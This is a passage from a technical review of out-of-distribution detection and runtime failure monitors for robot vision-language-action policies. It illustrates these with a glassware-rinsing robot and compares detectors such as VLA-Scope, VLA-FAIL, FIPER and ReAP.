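Larger networks also lacked features needed to detect some OOD images. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features, using photographs labelled as normal or OOD. As with DINOv2, the classifier still made errors on new photographs from the harder collections. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That may be too strong, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more of the photographs.

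Irrelevant features can hide a change in a relevant one. Suppose a network has 384 independent features that follow a Gaussian distribution in normal images. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal image then averages 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. If an OOD image differs in only one feature, by five standard deviations, its squared distance is about 25 higher, which is less than one standard deviation of the squared distance. If the detector used only 32 features, including the relevant one, that standard deviation would be 8, and an increase of 25 would stand out.

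Li and colleagues tested how much choosing the right features would help. They used principal component analysis, which combines features into new ones, ranked by how much they vary. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best detection on a given OOD collection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 percentage points on average.

An engineer couldn't choose which components to keep without examples of the OOD images, and a choice that suits one collection can be bad for another. In one network, keeping the 32 components that suited ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other categories, improved detection of that collection but worsened detection of photographs of textures and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

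The colour of an unfamiliar object can affect whether a detector catches it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. One network classified skin lesions, and the OOD images showed skin with ink marks. The AUROC of Mahalanobis detection was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the other methods also did worse when the unfamiliar object differed in colour from the region the network had learned to examine.

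Anthony and colleagues tested whether colour was responsible by recolouring the colour charts in some skin photographs without changing the charts' texture. They suggest that differences in colour mostly affect features that already vary a lot among normal images, to which Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. Removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features reduced the effect for several methods. But an engineer would first have to know that colour was the problem, and removing those directions could hide other unfamiliar objects that might differ from the training images mainly in colour.

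### Combining detectors

An engineer could run several detectors, since each may catch images the others miss. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a softmax confidence score after putting both on the same scale. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on photographs of textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Combining a feature-based score with the classifier's confidence can't recover a difference that is absent from the features, because the classifier computes its confidence from the same features. Several confidence scores also did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which the classifiers assigned to familiar categories with high confidence. Many normal photographs contain more than one object, so the classifier's confidence in any single label is rightly low. The AUROC for separating these photographs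 from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

Adding a different type of model may help more, but results from such models are also uneven. Li and colleagues scored each picture by the training error of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

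Every added detector also has its own false alarms. If two detectors each flag 5% of normal images and their errors are independent, 9.75% of normal images trigger at least one alarm. The engineer can raise the thresholds to bring this back to 5%, but each detector then misses more OOD images.

### Do the theorems apply to real scenes?

Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results don't explain why detectors often work well in practice. The theorems require a guarantee to hold even for the worst possible pair of distributions. In a laboratory, a worst case such as a single OOD input hidden in a tiny gap between normal ones is unlikely. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that analysing average cases might give more positive results. But worst cases do matter when someone alters an image to deceive a detector, because that person can search for changes the detector misses.

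The red cup example, though, requires only two laboratories with different habits and an object missing from the training images, even without an opponent. An average over many laboratories wouldn't help an engineer in a laboratory where the detector is wrong.

Good benchmark results, such as those of Mahalanobis distance with DINOv3 features, are stronger evidence that detection can work. But the two image collections in a benchmark often come from different sources and differ in many ways. A detector may use any of these differences, including ones that wouldn't exist between a familiar and an unfamiliar object on the same rack.

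*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* proposes a stricter test that randomly divides the categories of a single dataset into normal and OOD ones, so both groups share the same backgrounds, cameras and style. The paper reports that existing detectors trained without labels fail such tests when their features have little to do with the categories. In one example, the detector had to recognise unfamiliar facial expressions, but the network's features hardly depended on the mouth or eyebrows.

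The paper also proves a theorem about this failure. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, and a network's training task depends only on the first. If training keeps no more information than the task requires, the features contain nothing about the second part, so no detector that uses only those features can recognise a change in it. The proof assumes complete independence and perfect compression, which real networks only approximate, but detection can be unreliable even when the features contain a little information about the second part.

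### Can pretrained models supply the missing features?

A network trained on a large, varied image collection has probably learned to distinguish cats from dogs, even if the engineer's dataset has no dogs. This is the best reason to expect one detector could cover many kinds of novelty. Li and colleagues found clear improvements with scale. In the table, the score is softmax confidence, and the thresholds accept 95% of normal ImageNet photographs.

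| Network | Share of ImageNet-OOD missed | Share of textures missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet-1k | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Largest DINOv2 model | 56.2% | 48.0% |

Other scores did better with the same DINOv2 model, but using larger models did not remove either cause of error. When Li and colleagues compared twelve models, the features needed to recognise ImageNet-OOD improved very slowly with model size. The best of six detection methods still performed worse than the linear classifier trained on both kinds of photograph. Choosing the relevant features closed much of that gap, so the largest models still had useful features that the detectors didn't use.

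Some of the benefit of pretraining may come from the supposedly unfamiliar objects having appeared in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken. Prior exposure to objects such as funnels and plastic beakers would be useful on a robot, but it makes the benchmark overstate how well the model would detect something that was also missing from its pretraining.

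Newer models such as DINOv3 have continued to improve, even on near-OOD collections, so an engineer building a detector today should probably start with their features. Those features are still incomplete, because a network that compresses an image always discards some information, which may be what a user cares about.

Colour is a possible example, because DINO training makes a network less sensitive to it. If a laboratory uses red caps for acid bottles and blue caps for water bottles, DINO features may understate the difference, though they might still be excellent for recognising bottles.

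Better features can't settle the red cup example either. A pretrained model may identify the cup correctly in both laboratories, but the training images don't show whether it belongs in either one. A technician could settle that with a list of permitted objects, but the list wouldn't cover a knocked camera or steam on the lens.

Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't expect a universal OOD detection algorithm and should design different ones for different situations. *Position* (2026), a paper on representing uncertainty, similarly cites work that distinguishes between kinds of distribution shift. For the glassware robot, this could mean testing separately for foreign objects, changed lighting and a moved camera, since even the classifiers in *VLA-Scope* detect some kinds of change more reliably than others. Fang and colleagues leave open the question of when near-OOD inputs,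 such as a clear plastic beaker among glass ones, can be detected at all.

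## Does an unfamiliar image mean that the robot will fail?

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar image would not show whether the robot was about to fail. The glassware robot can succeed or fail on either kind of image:

| | Rinse succeeds | Rinse fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | A glass beaker in its usual place comes out clean | The rack looks normal, but the water pressure has dropped and detergent stays in the flask |
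| Unfamiliar image | Someone has put a blue mat under the rack, and the arm rinses as usual | Someone has knocked the camera, and the gripper closes beside the beaker |

An OOD alarm would stop the robot needlessly at the blue mat and stay silent when the water pressure drops.

A robot can often succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* tested OpenVLA, an openly released VLA with seven billion parameters, on five simulated tasks. It succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with ordinary images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. A change of colours caused no failures. A perfect OOD detector would flag all the covered images and none of the ordinary ones. Across these 200 attempts, it would catch 83 of the 126 failures, or 66%, but would also stop 17 attempts that would have succeeded.

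Covered images would probably be rarer in real use. Let e_in be the failure rate on normal images, e_out the failure rate on OOD images and α the share of attempts with OOD images. A perfect OOD detector then catches this share of all failures:

α · e_out / [α · e_out + (1 − α) · e_in]

OpenVLA fails in 43% of attempts with familiar images and 83% of attempts with a covered view. If one attempt in ten has a covered view, those attempts account for 18% of all failures. The other 82% happen on familiar images.

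### Judging a detector by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that a detector's purpose is to catch the model's errors, so engineers should judge it by how many it catches. To test how well OOD detection does this, they paired each of three labelled image collections with nine sets of OOD images. Some sets contained new categories, some contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and others contained images with small changes designed to mislead a classifier. They used two classifiers on each pairing, which gave 54 combinations. Since they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector.

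For new categories, this perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It caught a smaller share for the other kinds of change. Every error it missed was on a normal image. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

When an out-of-distribution detector rejects an image from a new category, it never rejects a correct answer, because a classifier can't give the right label to a category it wasn't trained on. This doesn't carry over to robots, because the movement a policy learned for a glass beaker may also work for a plastic one.

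Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to detect errors or OOD images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, had the highest detection rate for errors but not for OOD images. An engineer who relied on OOD benchmarks could therefore choose the wrong detector for catching errors.

As a simple improvement, they suggest fitting the detector only to training images that the model handles correctly. One of their classifiers mislabelled 127 of its own 50,000 training pictures. Leaving out such pictures raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with little effect on the share of its alarms that were correct. For the glassware robot, an engineer could leave out frames where the policy's output differs greatly from what the technician did.

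These experiments used image classifiers, which give each picture a single answer that is either right or wrong. A robot can often recover from a poor movement, so an error on one image does not necessarily lead to a failed rinse.

### Predicting failure after a change

*VLA-Scope* examines both questions on the same robot rollouts, using a version of OpenVLA adapted to ten simulated tasks. It collected 500 normal starting inputs and ran 1,400 rollouts, 200 under each of seven kinds of change. The robot succeeded in 751 rollouts and failed in 649.

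The first part of the system checks the opening image and instruction before the robot moves. It averages OpenVLA's features for the image and for the text, and passes both averages to two simple classifiers. One detects whether the input is OOD, and the other identifies the kind of change. The researchers tested both on tasks left out of training. OOD detection reached an AUROC of 0.9454, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2% at the chosen threshold.

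| What changed | Detection rate | Kind identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 100% | 97% |
| Robot's starting pose | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Background | 91% | 94.5% |
| Image noise | 89% | 90% |
| Wording of the instruction | 85% | 100% |
| Lighting | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Object layout | 61% | 84.5% |

Reading the instruction makes a large difference in one row of the table, the reworded instructions. A version that used only the image detected 18 of the 200, while the full version detected 170.

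The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for changed layouts to 77.5% for changed camera positions. But the kind of change did not determine whether a rollout failed. Each of the 70 combinations of task and change had 20 rollouts, which included both successes and failures.

The published counts also show how well the OOD detector would work as a failure alarm. It flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 changed inputs and missed 216, of which 45 led to failures. It flagged 93% of the failures, but also 77% of the successes. About half of the flagged rollouts failed, compared with about a fifth of the missed ones. An alarm therefore meant a higher risk of failure, but stopping the robot at every alarm would have prevented 580 successful attempts.

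For this reason, the system has a separate failure predictor, which starts after ten actions and updates its estimate after each new one. Its inputs are the kind of change, 14 summaries of the robot's commands so far (such as how large the movements were and how often the gripper command switched), and a compressed average of OpenVLA's features. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total ℓ, and converts this into a probability of failure:

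1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

Across all 1,400 changed rollouts, the predictor's AUROC was 0.6852 after ten actions, 0.7675 after 30 and 0.8497 after 60. A rollout could last up to 220 actions. A version given only the type of change had an AUROC of 0.6739, so most of the useful information came from what happened during the rollout.

With a threshold of 0.5, the estimate after 60 actions flagged 71% of the failures and 12.5% of the successes. A robot that stopped at its first alarm would do worse, because the estimate fluctuates. By the 60th action, the estimate had crossed the threshold at least once in 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes. Some failures also have no obvious early signs. In one such rollout, with a changed background, the estimated risk was 42% after 60 actions. The arm then hardly moved for about 110 actions, and the rollout ran out of time.

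The researchers trained both parts of the system on labelled examples of the same seven kinds of change that appeared in the tests. They held out whole tasks but never a whole kind of change, so the results don't show how the system would handle an eighth kind. A nearest-neighbour detector that used only normal inputs reached an AUROC of 0.8176 for OOD detection, which may better indicate how well unforeseen changes can be detected. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, a failure monitor trained on covered images did worse on a different kind of change. Its AUROC for recognising the moments before a failure fell from 0.972 on covered images to 0.689 when the camera image shifted about instead.

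The system also produces no failure estimate for inputs it classifies as normal, so it would not warn of the failure with low water pressure.

### Does a more unfamiliar input mean a higher risk?

A detector's score might still be useful if the most unfamiliar inputs led to failure most often. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested two novelty scores on the VLA π0.5. They computed both from the policy's features and fitted them to 50 successful normal rollouts. The cluster score is the distance from a new input's features to the nearest group of normal features. For the imitation score, one network learns to copy another's outputs on normal features, and the score is its error on new ones.

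The table shows how well the scores separated failures from successes in rollouts where the researchers had moved objects. Each row covers 500 such rollouts.

| Group of tasks | Success rate | AUROC, cluster score | AUROC, imitation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 43.8% | 0.782 | 0.815 |
| Different objects | 21.0% | 0.369 | 0.604 |
| Different goals | 32.8% | 0.648 | 0.859 |

In the tasks with different objects, the cluster score was worse than chance, so failed rollouts usually looked more familiar than successful ones. An engineer can't assume that a higher novelty score means a higher risk without testing this on the robot's own tasks.

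### Counting only changes that make the robot worse

Another option is to define OOD by its effect on the task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts new conditions as OOD only if the policy does worse in them, on average, than under the training distribution. Each attempt has a cost from 0 to 1. For grasping, the cost is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so the average cost is the failure rate.

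Nobody knows the exact failure rate under the training distribution, so the method uses an upper bound, b. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics used to calculate a limit on how much worse a learned program can do on new cases than on its training cases. It equals the failure rate in training plus a margin. The margin shrinks with more training examples and grows as training moves the policy further from a starting point the engineer fixed before seeing the data. For an arm that had learned to lift 500 simulated mugs, b was 10%, with 99% confidence.

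The robot then makes n attempts in the new conditions. Suppose a share f of them fail, and f is greater than b. If the true failure rate were still at most b, the probability of a result at least this bad would be no more than

e^(−2n(f − b)²)

Suppose the glassware robot has the same 10% bound and fails on three of its first four plastic beakers. Then f is 0.75 and the probability is at most e^(−2 × 4 × 0.65²), or 3.4%. With the usual 5% cut-off, the engineer would call plastic beakers OOD. A smaller deterioration takes many more attempts to detect, about 38 if the robot failed on 30% of plastic beakers. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the engineer chose their number in advance.

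A second test can show that the new conditions are no worse than the training conditions. It requires the failure rate in the new conditions to be clearly below a lower bound on the failure rate in training. If the policy seldom fails in training, that bound is at or near zero, which makes the test hard or impossible to pass. When neither test gives a clear result, the answer is "unknown".

In experiments, the method flagged bowls as OOD for the mug-lifting policy after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. Farid and colleagues also trained a small drone to avoid obstacles. In one test, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that hardly affected the drone's performance. A detector based on softmax confidence flagged every set of ten trials, while their method flagged 0.1% of them. In another test, they used a fan to blow the real drone off course. The drone's depth images don't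 show wind, but the method detected the strongest wind from ten flights because the drone came closer to the obstacles.

This definition fits the engineer's concern much better than novelty does, but the robot has to risk failing to apply it. Three failures may be acceptable with plastic beakers but not with acid bottles. Someone or something must also measure the result of every attempt. Because the definition applies to a set of attempts, it can't be used to stop the arm before the first beaker breaks. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future, which would bring back the problem of predicting failure.

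It is also unclear whether a large VLA could have a useful bound of this kind. In the mug experiment, training adjusted only the distribution of ten numbers fed to the network, not the network's weights. An engineer could instead estimate b from new trials under the training conditions, which works for any policy but takes more robot time.

### Reasons to flag harmless novelty

Guérin and colleagues treat OOD detection as a substitute for error detection. Dario and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later gave it a separate purpose and tested both an OOD monitor and an error monitor on their runway-detection network. The OOD monitor checks whether an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are) lie within limits taken from the training images. The error monitor checks whether the network's features lie within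 ranges recorded when its output was correct.

All figures in the table are shares of all the images in that row.

| Images | Network wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: correct results rejected | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
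| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

On ordinary images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the error monitor rejected fewer than half as many correct results. On noisy images, the error monitor missed most of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it depends on the network it monitors, so the noise disrupts both. The OOD monitor caught every error on the noisy images by rejecting nearly all of the images. The researchers consider this acceptable for rare kinds of damage, but they judge the overall number of false rejections too high for safety-critical use.

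In a robot experiment, *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) also found that combining OOD detection with failure detection worked better than using either alone. The paper suggests that OOD detection flags broadly unfamiliar situations before anything has gone wrong, while failure detection picks up small errors at critical moments, such as a slightly misplaced grip.

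A success on an unfamiliar image is also weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. If the glassware robot completes ten rinses in sunlight without a failure, its true failure rate in sunlight could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). An engineer who discards those images as harmless loses the chance to test the robot properly in sunlight.

Unfamiliar images are also useful for retraining. Sinha and colleagues note that robot fleets collect more data than anyone can store or label, and that saving data only after a failure isn't enough because a reliable robot rarely fails. *RECALL* (2026) found that new demonstrations improved a VLA more when people recorded them in situations where the model was uncertain than when people chose situations without knowing its uncertainty. Keller and colleagues found that novelty, measured by their feature-similarity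 score, can also guide the choice.

A false alarm does much less harm when it only saves a picture than when it stops the arm. An engineer can therefore set a low novelty threshold for saving images and let a failure detector decide when to stop. Li and colleagues warn that handling a change well can conflict with detecting it, because designers make vision networks insensitive to harmless changes. If retraining teaches the policy to ignore sunlight, its features may no longer show whether the sun is out. A separate vision network that the engineer leaves unchanged could still detect the sunlit images.

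## What is gained by watching the robot's actions and progress as well?

Besides the camera image, a failure detector can use the movements the glassware robot's policy has planned, the policy's features and a record of the rinse so far. In *VLA-Scope*, failure predictions improved as this record grew. Suppose the gripper is above a flask and the picture looks ordinary, but the policy outputs movements to the left, then right, then left again. An image detector would score these pictures as normal, even though the rinse is probably about to go wrong.

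Some recent detectors compare successive plans or measure how much the possible plans differ. Others use the policy's features, predict what the scene will look like after the next movement, or use a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

### Comparing one plan with the next

A VLA outputs short sequences of movements called action chunks. The robot carries out the first few movements, takes a new picture and computes a new chunk. If a chunk contains 20 movements and the robot carries out the first ten, the other ten cover the same period as the start of the next chunk, so a detector can compare the two.

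For example, the old chunk might put the gripper 20, 22 and 24 mm from the edge of the rack over the next three steps, while the new one puts it at 21, 23 and 25 mm. The average difference is 1 mm. If the new chunk puts it at 10, 8 and 6 mm instead, the average difference is 14 mm.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes STAC, a detector of this kind. Many policies produce movements by gradually turning random noise into a plan, so the same picture can lead to different plans. STAC samples many plans at every step and measures how much the distribution of movements has changed since the last step, over the time period that both sets of plans cover.

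Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a cheaper version that needs only the plan the robot is already following. For each direction d and each of the n overlapping steps i, it compares the old planned position with the new one:

average over d and i of | old(i, d) − new(i, d) | / v(d)

Here v(d) is the range of positions in the overlapping part of the new plan. In the example, this range is 4 mm both times, so the scores are 0.25 and 3.5. Dividing by the range makes a 1 mm mismatch count for more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. A minimum value for v(d) stops the score from becoming huge when the arm is almost still.

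A policy may also change its plan harmlessly, for example by switching from one beaker to another. To ignore brief changes, VLA-FAIL smooths the score by adding 0.9 times the previous smoothed value to 0.1 times the latest score. This delays the alarm. If the glassware robot made two plans a second, the smoothed score would take about 3.5 seconds to reflect half of a sudden, lasting rise in disagreement.

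### The spread among possible plans

Sampling many plans for one image also shows how uncertain the policy's output is. The variance across an ensemble measures something similar, but it is misleading when a task has several good solutions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy instead.

Suppose one beaker stands 50 mm to the left of the gripper and another 50 mm to the right. Of 32 sampled plans, 16 end at each beaker. The variance of the end positions is 2,500 mm², although every plan leads to a beaker. Suppose instead that the 32 plans end at eight evenly spaced points between 35 mm left and 35 mm right, four at each, where there is only bare rack. The variance falls to 525 mm², although the policy's output is much less definite.

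To compute the entropy, sort the end positions into bins 10 mm wide and let pₖ be the share of plans in bin k:

−Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy is 1 bit for the two beakers and 3 bits for the scattered plans, so the scattered plans score higher, as they should. Römer and colleagues compute the entropy at each step of the plan and add up the results.

### Training a detector on successes alone

Engineers often have few recordings of failures, because breaking glassware is expensive and nobody can stage every possible accident. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores that require only successful examples. Its framework, FAIL-Detect, computes one score at each step from the policy's inputs, its planned movements or both, and compares it with a threshold that varies during the task.

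The score that did best overall, logpZO, uses the policy's image features and the robot's joint state. A network learns to turn random noise into normal inputs of this kind, and the detector runs it in reverse on each new input. The score is the sum of the squares of the resulting numbers, which should be about the size of ordinary noise for a normal input and larger for an unusual one.

Xu and colleagues tested four simulated tasks, both under normal conditions and with the camera shifted by 10 cm partway through. They used two measures of accuracy, which gave 16 comparisons. logpZO came first in ten and STAC in three. With the best score picked for each case, accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, so guessing gives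 50%. These averages are optimistic for an engineer, who has to choose a score before seeing the results.

logpZO was also much faster. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled plans. STAC usually raised its alarm later than the time at which an average successful rollout finished.

Römer and colleagues found a likely reason for this delay. STAC adds up its scores from the start of the rollout, so the total keeps growing as long as the robot keeps trying. Failed rollouts tend to last longest, so the total partly measures elapsed time. Seligmann and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by letting every rollout run to the time limit, even after the robot succeeded.

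Xu and colleagues noticed that when the robot's state was added to the images, the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the visual features. Because of this weakness, the glassware robot's score might change when the gripper closes early but not when the flask is cracked.

### How VLA-FAIL works

VLA-FAIL also needs no examples of failure. It combines plan disagreement with the Mahalanobis distance of the VLA's features, taken just before its last layer. Each movement in the plan has its own list of 1,024 features.

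Before the robot starts work, Seligmann and colleagues run the VLA once over the demonstrations used to adapt it to the task. For each position in the plan, they record the average features and their covariance matrix. The features also depend on the random noise from which the VLA builds a plan, so the distance could change even when the picture stayed the same. To prevent this, they draw one noise sample, reuse it every time, and take the features from the first step of turning noise into a plan.

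During a rollout, the detector computes the squared distance for each position in the plan and keeps the largest. It also computes the smoothed disagreement between the last plan and the new one. It raises an alarm if either number reaches its threshold. The distance isn't smoothed, so the first unfamiliar input can trigger an alarm.

All of this adds little computing time. On one graphics card, the time to produce a plan rose from 77 to 78 milliseconds for the VLA π0.5 and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for the smaller X-VLA. Preparation took about an hour per task and requires access to the demonstrations.

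### Results on six real tasks

Seligmann and colleagues adapted both VLAs to six tasks on a real arm, with 100 demonstrations for each:

- **Blocks:** stack one small wooden block on another.
- **Drawer:** open a drawer, put all the red cubes in it and close it.
- **Cups:** put one of several cups into another.
- **Kitchen:** move a toy carrot from a pan to a pot, put the lid back on and place the pan in a sink.
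- **Stack T:** stand one T-shaped object upright and place another on top.
- **Mixer:** open a toy mixer, put in the cup named in the instruction and close it.

Some rollouts had unusual starting conditions, such as extra objects or positions outside the range in the demonstrations, but the task was always possible.

The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the detection rate goes from 0 to 1. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that raises alarms at random scores the share of rollouts that failed, so the third column is the baseline for each result.

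| Task | VLA | Share that failed | Plan disagreement | Feature distance | VLA-FAIL (both signals) | Entropy of 32 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Blocks | π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Drawer | X-VLA | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Cups | X-VLA | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
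| Cups | π0.5 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Kitchen | X-VLA | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Kitchen | π0.5 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Stack T | X-VLA | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack T | π0.5 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Mixer | X-VLA | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Mixer | π0.5 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Every signal does well in some rows and badly in others. With π0.5 on the Kitchen task, plan disagreement was almost perfect, while feature distance was not far above chance. Feature distance did better on Drawer with both VLAs. Entropy was best on Mixer with π0.5 but close to chance on Drawer with the same VLA.

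Seligmann and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to how the robot fails. Plan disagreement works well when a failing arm makes quick, jerky movements. If the arm repeats the same failed grasp or makes a stock movement that doesn't fit the scene, successive plans agree, and feature distance is more useful.

STAC's scores varied even more. With X-VLA, it scored 0.98 on Cups but below chance on the other five real tasks. On the simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks, it averaged 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π0.5. Testing only one of these combinations could therefore mislead an engineer about how well STAC works in general.

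Plan disagreement alone scored highest on average over the twelve rows, at 0.89, compared with 0.86 for VLA-FAIL, which combines it with feature distance, and 0.82 for feature distance alone. But VLA-FAIL never scored below the weaker of the two signals, so it is a safer choice for an engineer who can't tell in advance which signal will suit the task. It also did slightly better on a second measure that penalises both late and false alarms, averaging 0.25 compared with about 0.26 for either signal alone (lower is better).

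The benefit of an extra signal is clearer at fixed thresholds. On Stack T with π0.5, plan disagreement flagged 35% of failures and feature distance flagged 53%, while raising an alarm when either signal crossed its threshold caught 66%. None of the three methods raised a false alarm, though only about a dozen successful rollouts were left for this test. On Drawer with π0.5, using both signals raised the detection rate to 69%, from 50% for plan disagreement and 61% for feature distance. But the false-alarm rate rose to 33%, from 25% for plan disagreement and 12% for feature distance.

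The performance of feature distance also depends on the noise sample. Seligmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with three fixed noise samples, and the 95% confidence interval for Kitchen with π0.5 ran from 0.41 to 0.82. An engineer who draws an unlucky sample could therefore get a poor detector.

Some failures produce neither inconsistent plans nor unfamiliar features. For example, a VLA told to rinse the flask on the left might smoothly rinse the one on the right. Seligmann and colleagues list ignored instructions and confident stops among the failures that VLA-FAIL can miss.

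### An alarm for either signal or only for both

Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when two scores exceed their thresholds at the same time. One is the entropy of the sampled plans. The other is an imitation score like Lee and Har's, which measures how unfamiliar the policy's input features are. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps.

Raising an alarm only when the image features are unfamiliar and the robot's plans are indefinite helps avoid false alarms over harmless changes. If someone puts a blue mat under the glassware rack, the features may be unfamiliar while the plans remain definite, so there is no alarm. The drawback is that this rule misses failures that show only one of the two signs.

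Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They used 50 successful rollouts to train and calibrate it for each simulated task and ten for each real one. They also tried both alarm rules with the same kind of constant threshold:

| Alarm rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
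| Both signals | 59% | 13% | 45% of the time limit |
| Either signal | 93% | 57% | 20% of the time limit |

Requiring both signals before raising an alarm removes most false alarms but misses many failures and takes longer. With thresholds that varied during the task, this rule caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the time limit, with a false-alarm rate of 35%. That rate might be acceptable if a person checks the robot after each alarm, but an arm that stopped for every alarm would interrupt about one successful rinse in three. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either signal when a missed failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

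The detectors were compared by timestep-wise accuracy, a score that reflects both accuracy and speed. It is the average of the credit earned on failures and the share of successes without an alarm. A detected failure earns more credit the earlier the alarm comes, and a missed one earns none. A detector that always raises an alarm immediately scores 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm.

FIPER had the highest average, 0.65, compared with 0.63 for entropy alone and 0.60 for logpZO, but it came first on only one of the five tasks, the chair. On the pretzel task, entropy alone scored 0.75 and FIPER 0.68, because waiting for the second signal delayed the alarm. Römer and colleagues also picked each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on a new task.

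### Judging progress

An arm that stalls above the sink produces nearly identical plans, so plan disagreement stays low. Sentinel, the detector STAC was developed for, adds a vision-language model for such cases. The model uses video of the rollout and a description of the task to answer questions about whether the robot is making progress.

The two parts run side by side. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* argues that erratic movement needs a fast response because the arm may hit something, while a stalled robot can usually wait for a slower model. Sentinel needs successful rollouts to calibrate STAC, but no examples of failure. Across simulated and real tasks, it detected more than 97% of the failures of diffusion policies, which build their plans from noise. This detection rate has to be read together with the false-alarm rate.

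A model's assessment of progress can also be wrong, as Zhou and colleagues found when an arm moved towards the wrong compartment. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer, which estimates how much of a task a robot has completed, to detect failures, but the adapted model gave some failed rollouts high progress scores. A gripper that closes just beside a beaker can look much like one that has picked it up.

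### Monitors trained on failures

SAFE, published in 2025, trains a small network on the VLA's internal features to distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones. VLA-FAIL uses similar features but measures only how far they lie from the training examples. SAFE can learn which differences indicate failure, provided it has enough recorded failures.

ReAP, from October 2026, tries to predict a failure before the robot makes the movement that causes it. Its first network reduces the current camera images to a summary of 256 numbers and estimates the risk from them. A second network uses this summary and the planned movements to predict what the summary will be after the robot makes them. The same risk estimator then scores the predicted summary, and ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk passes its threshold. For example, if the gripper is still clear of a flask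 but its next movement would tip the flask over, the current images may score as safe and the predicted summary as risky.

The training labels record only whether each rollout succeeded. For a successful one, the target risk is 0 throughout. For a failed one with T frames, the target for frame t is

t / (T − 1)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. The target therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, and nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. This is crude, since a flask may slip in an instant near the end, but it treats the early frames of a failed rollout as mostly normal.

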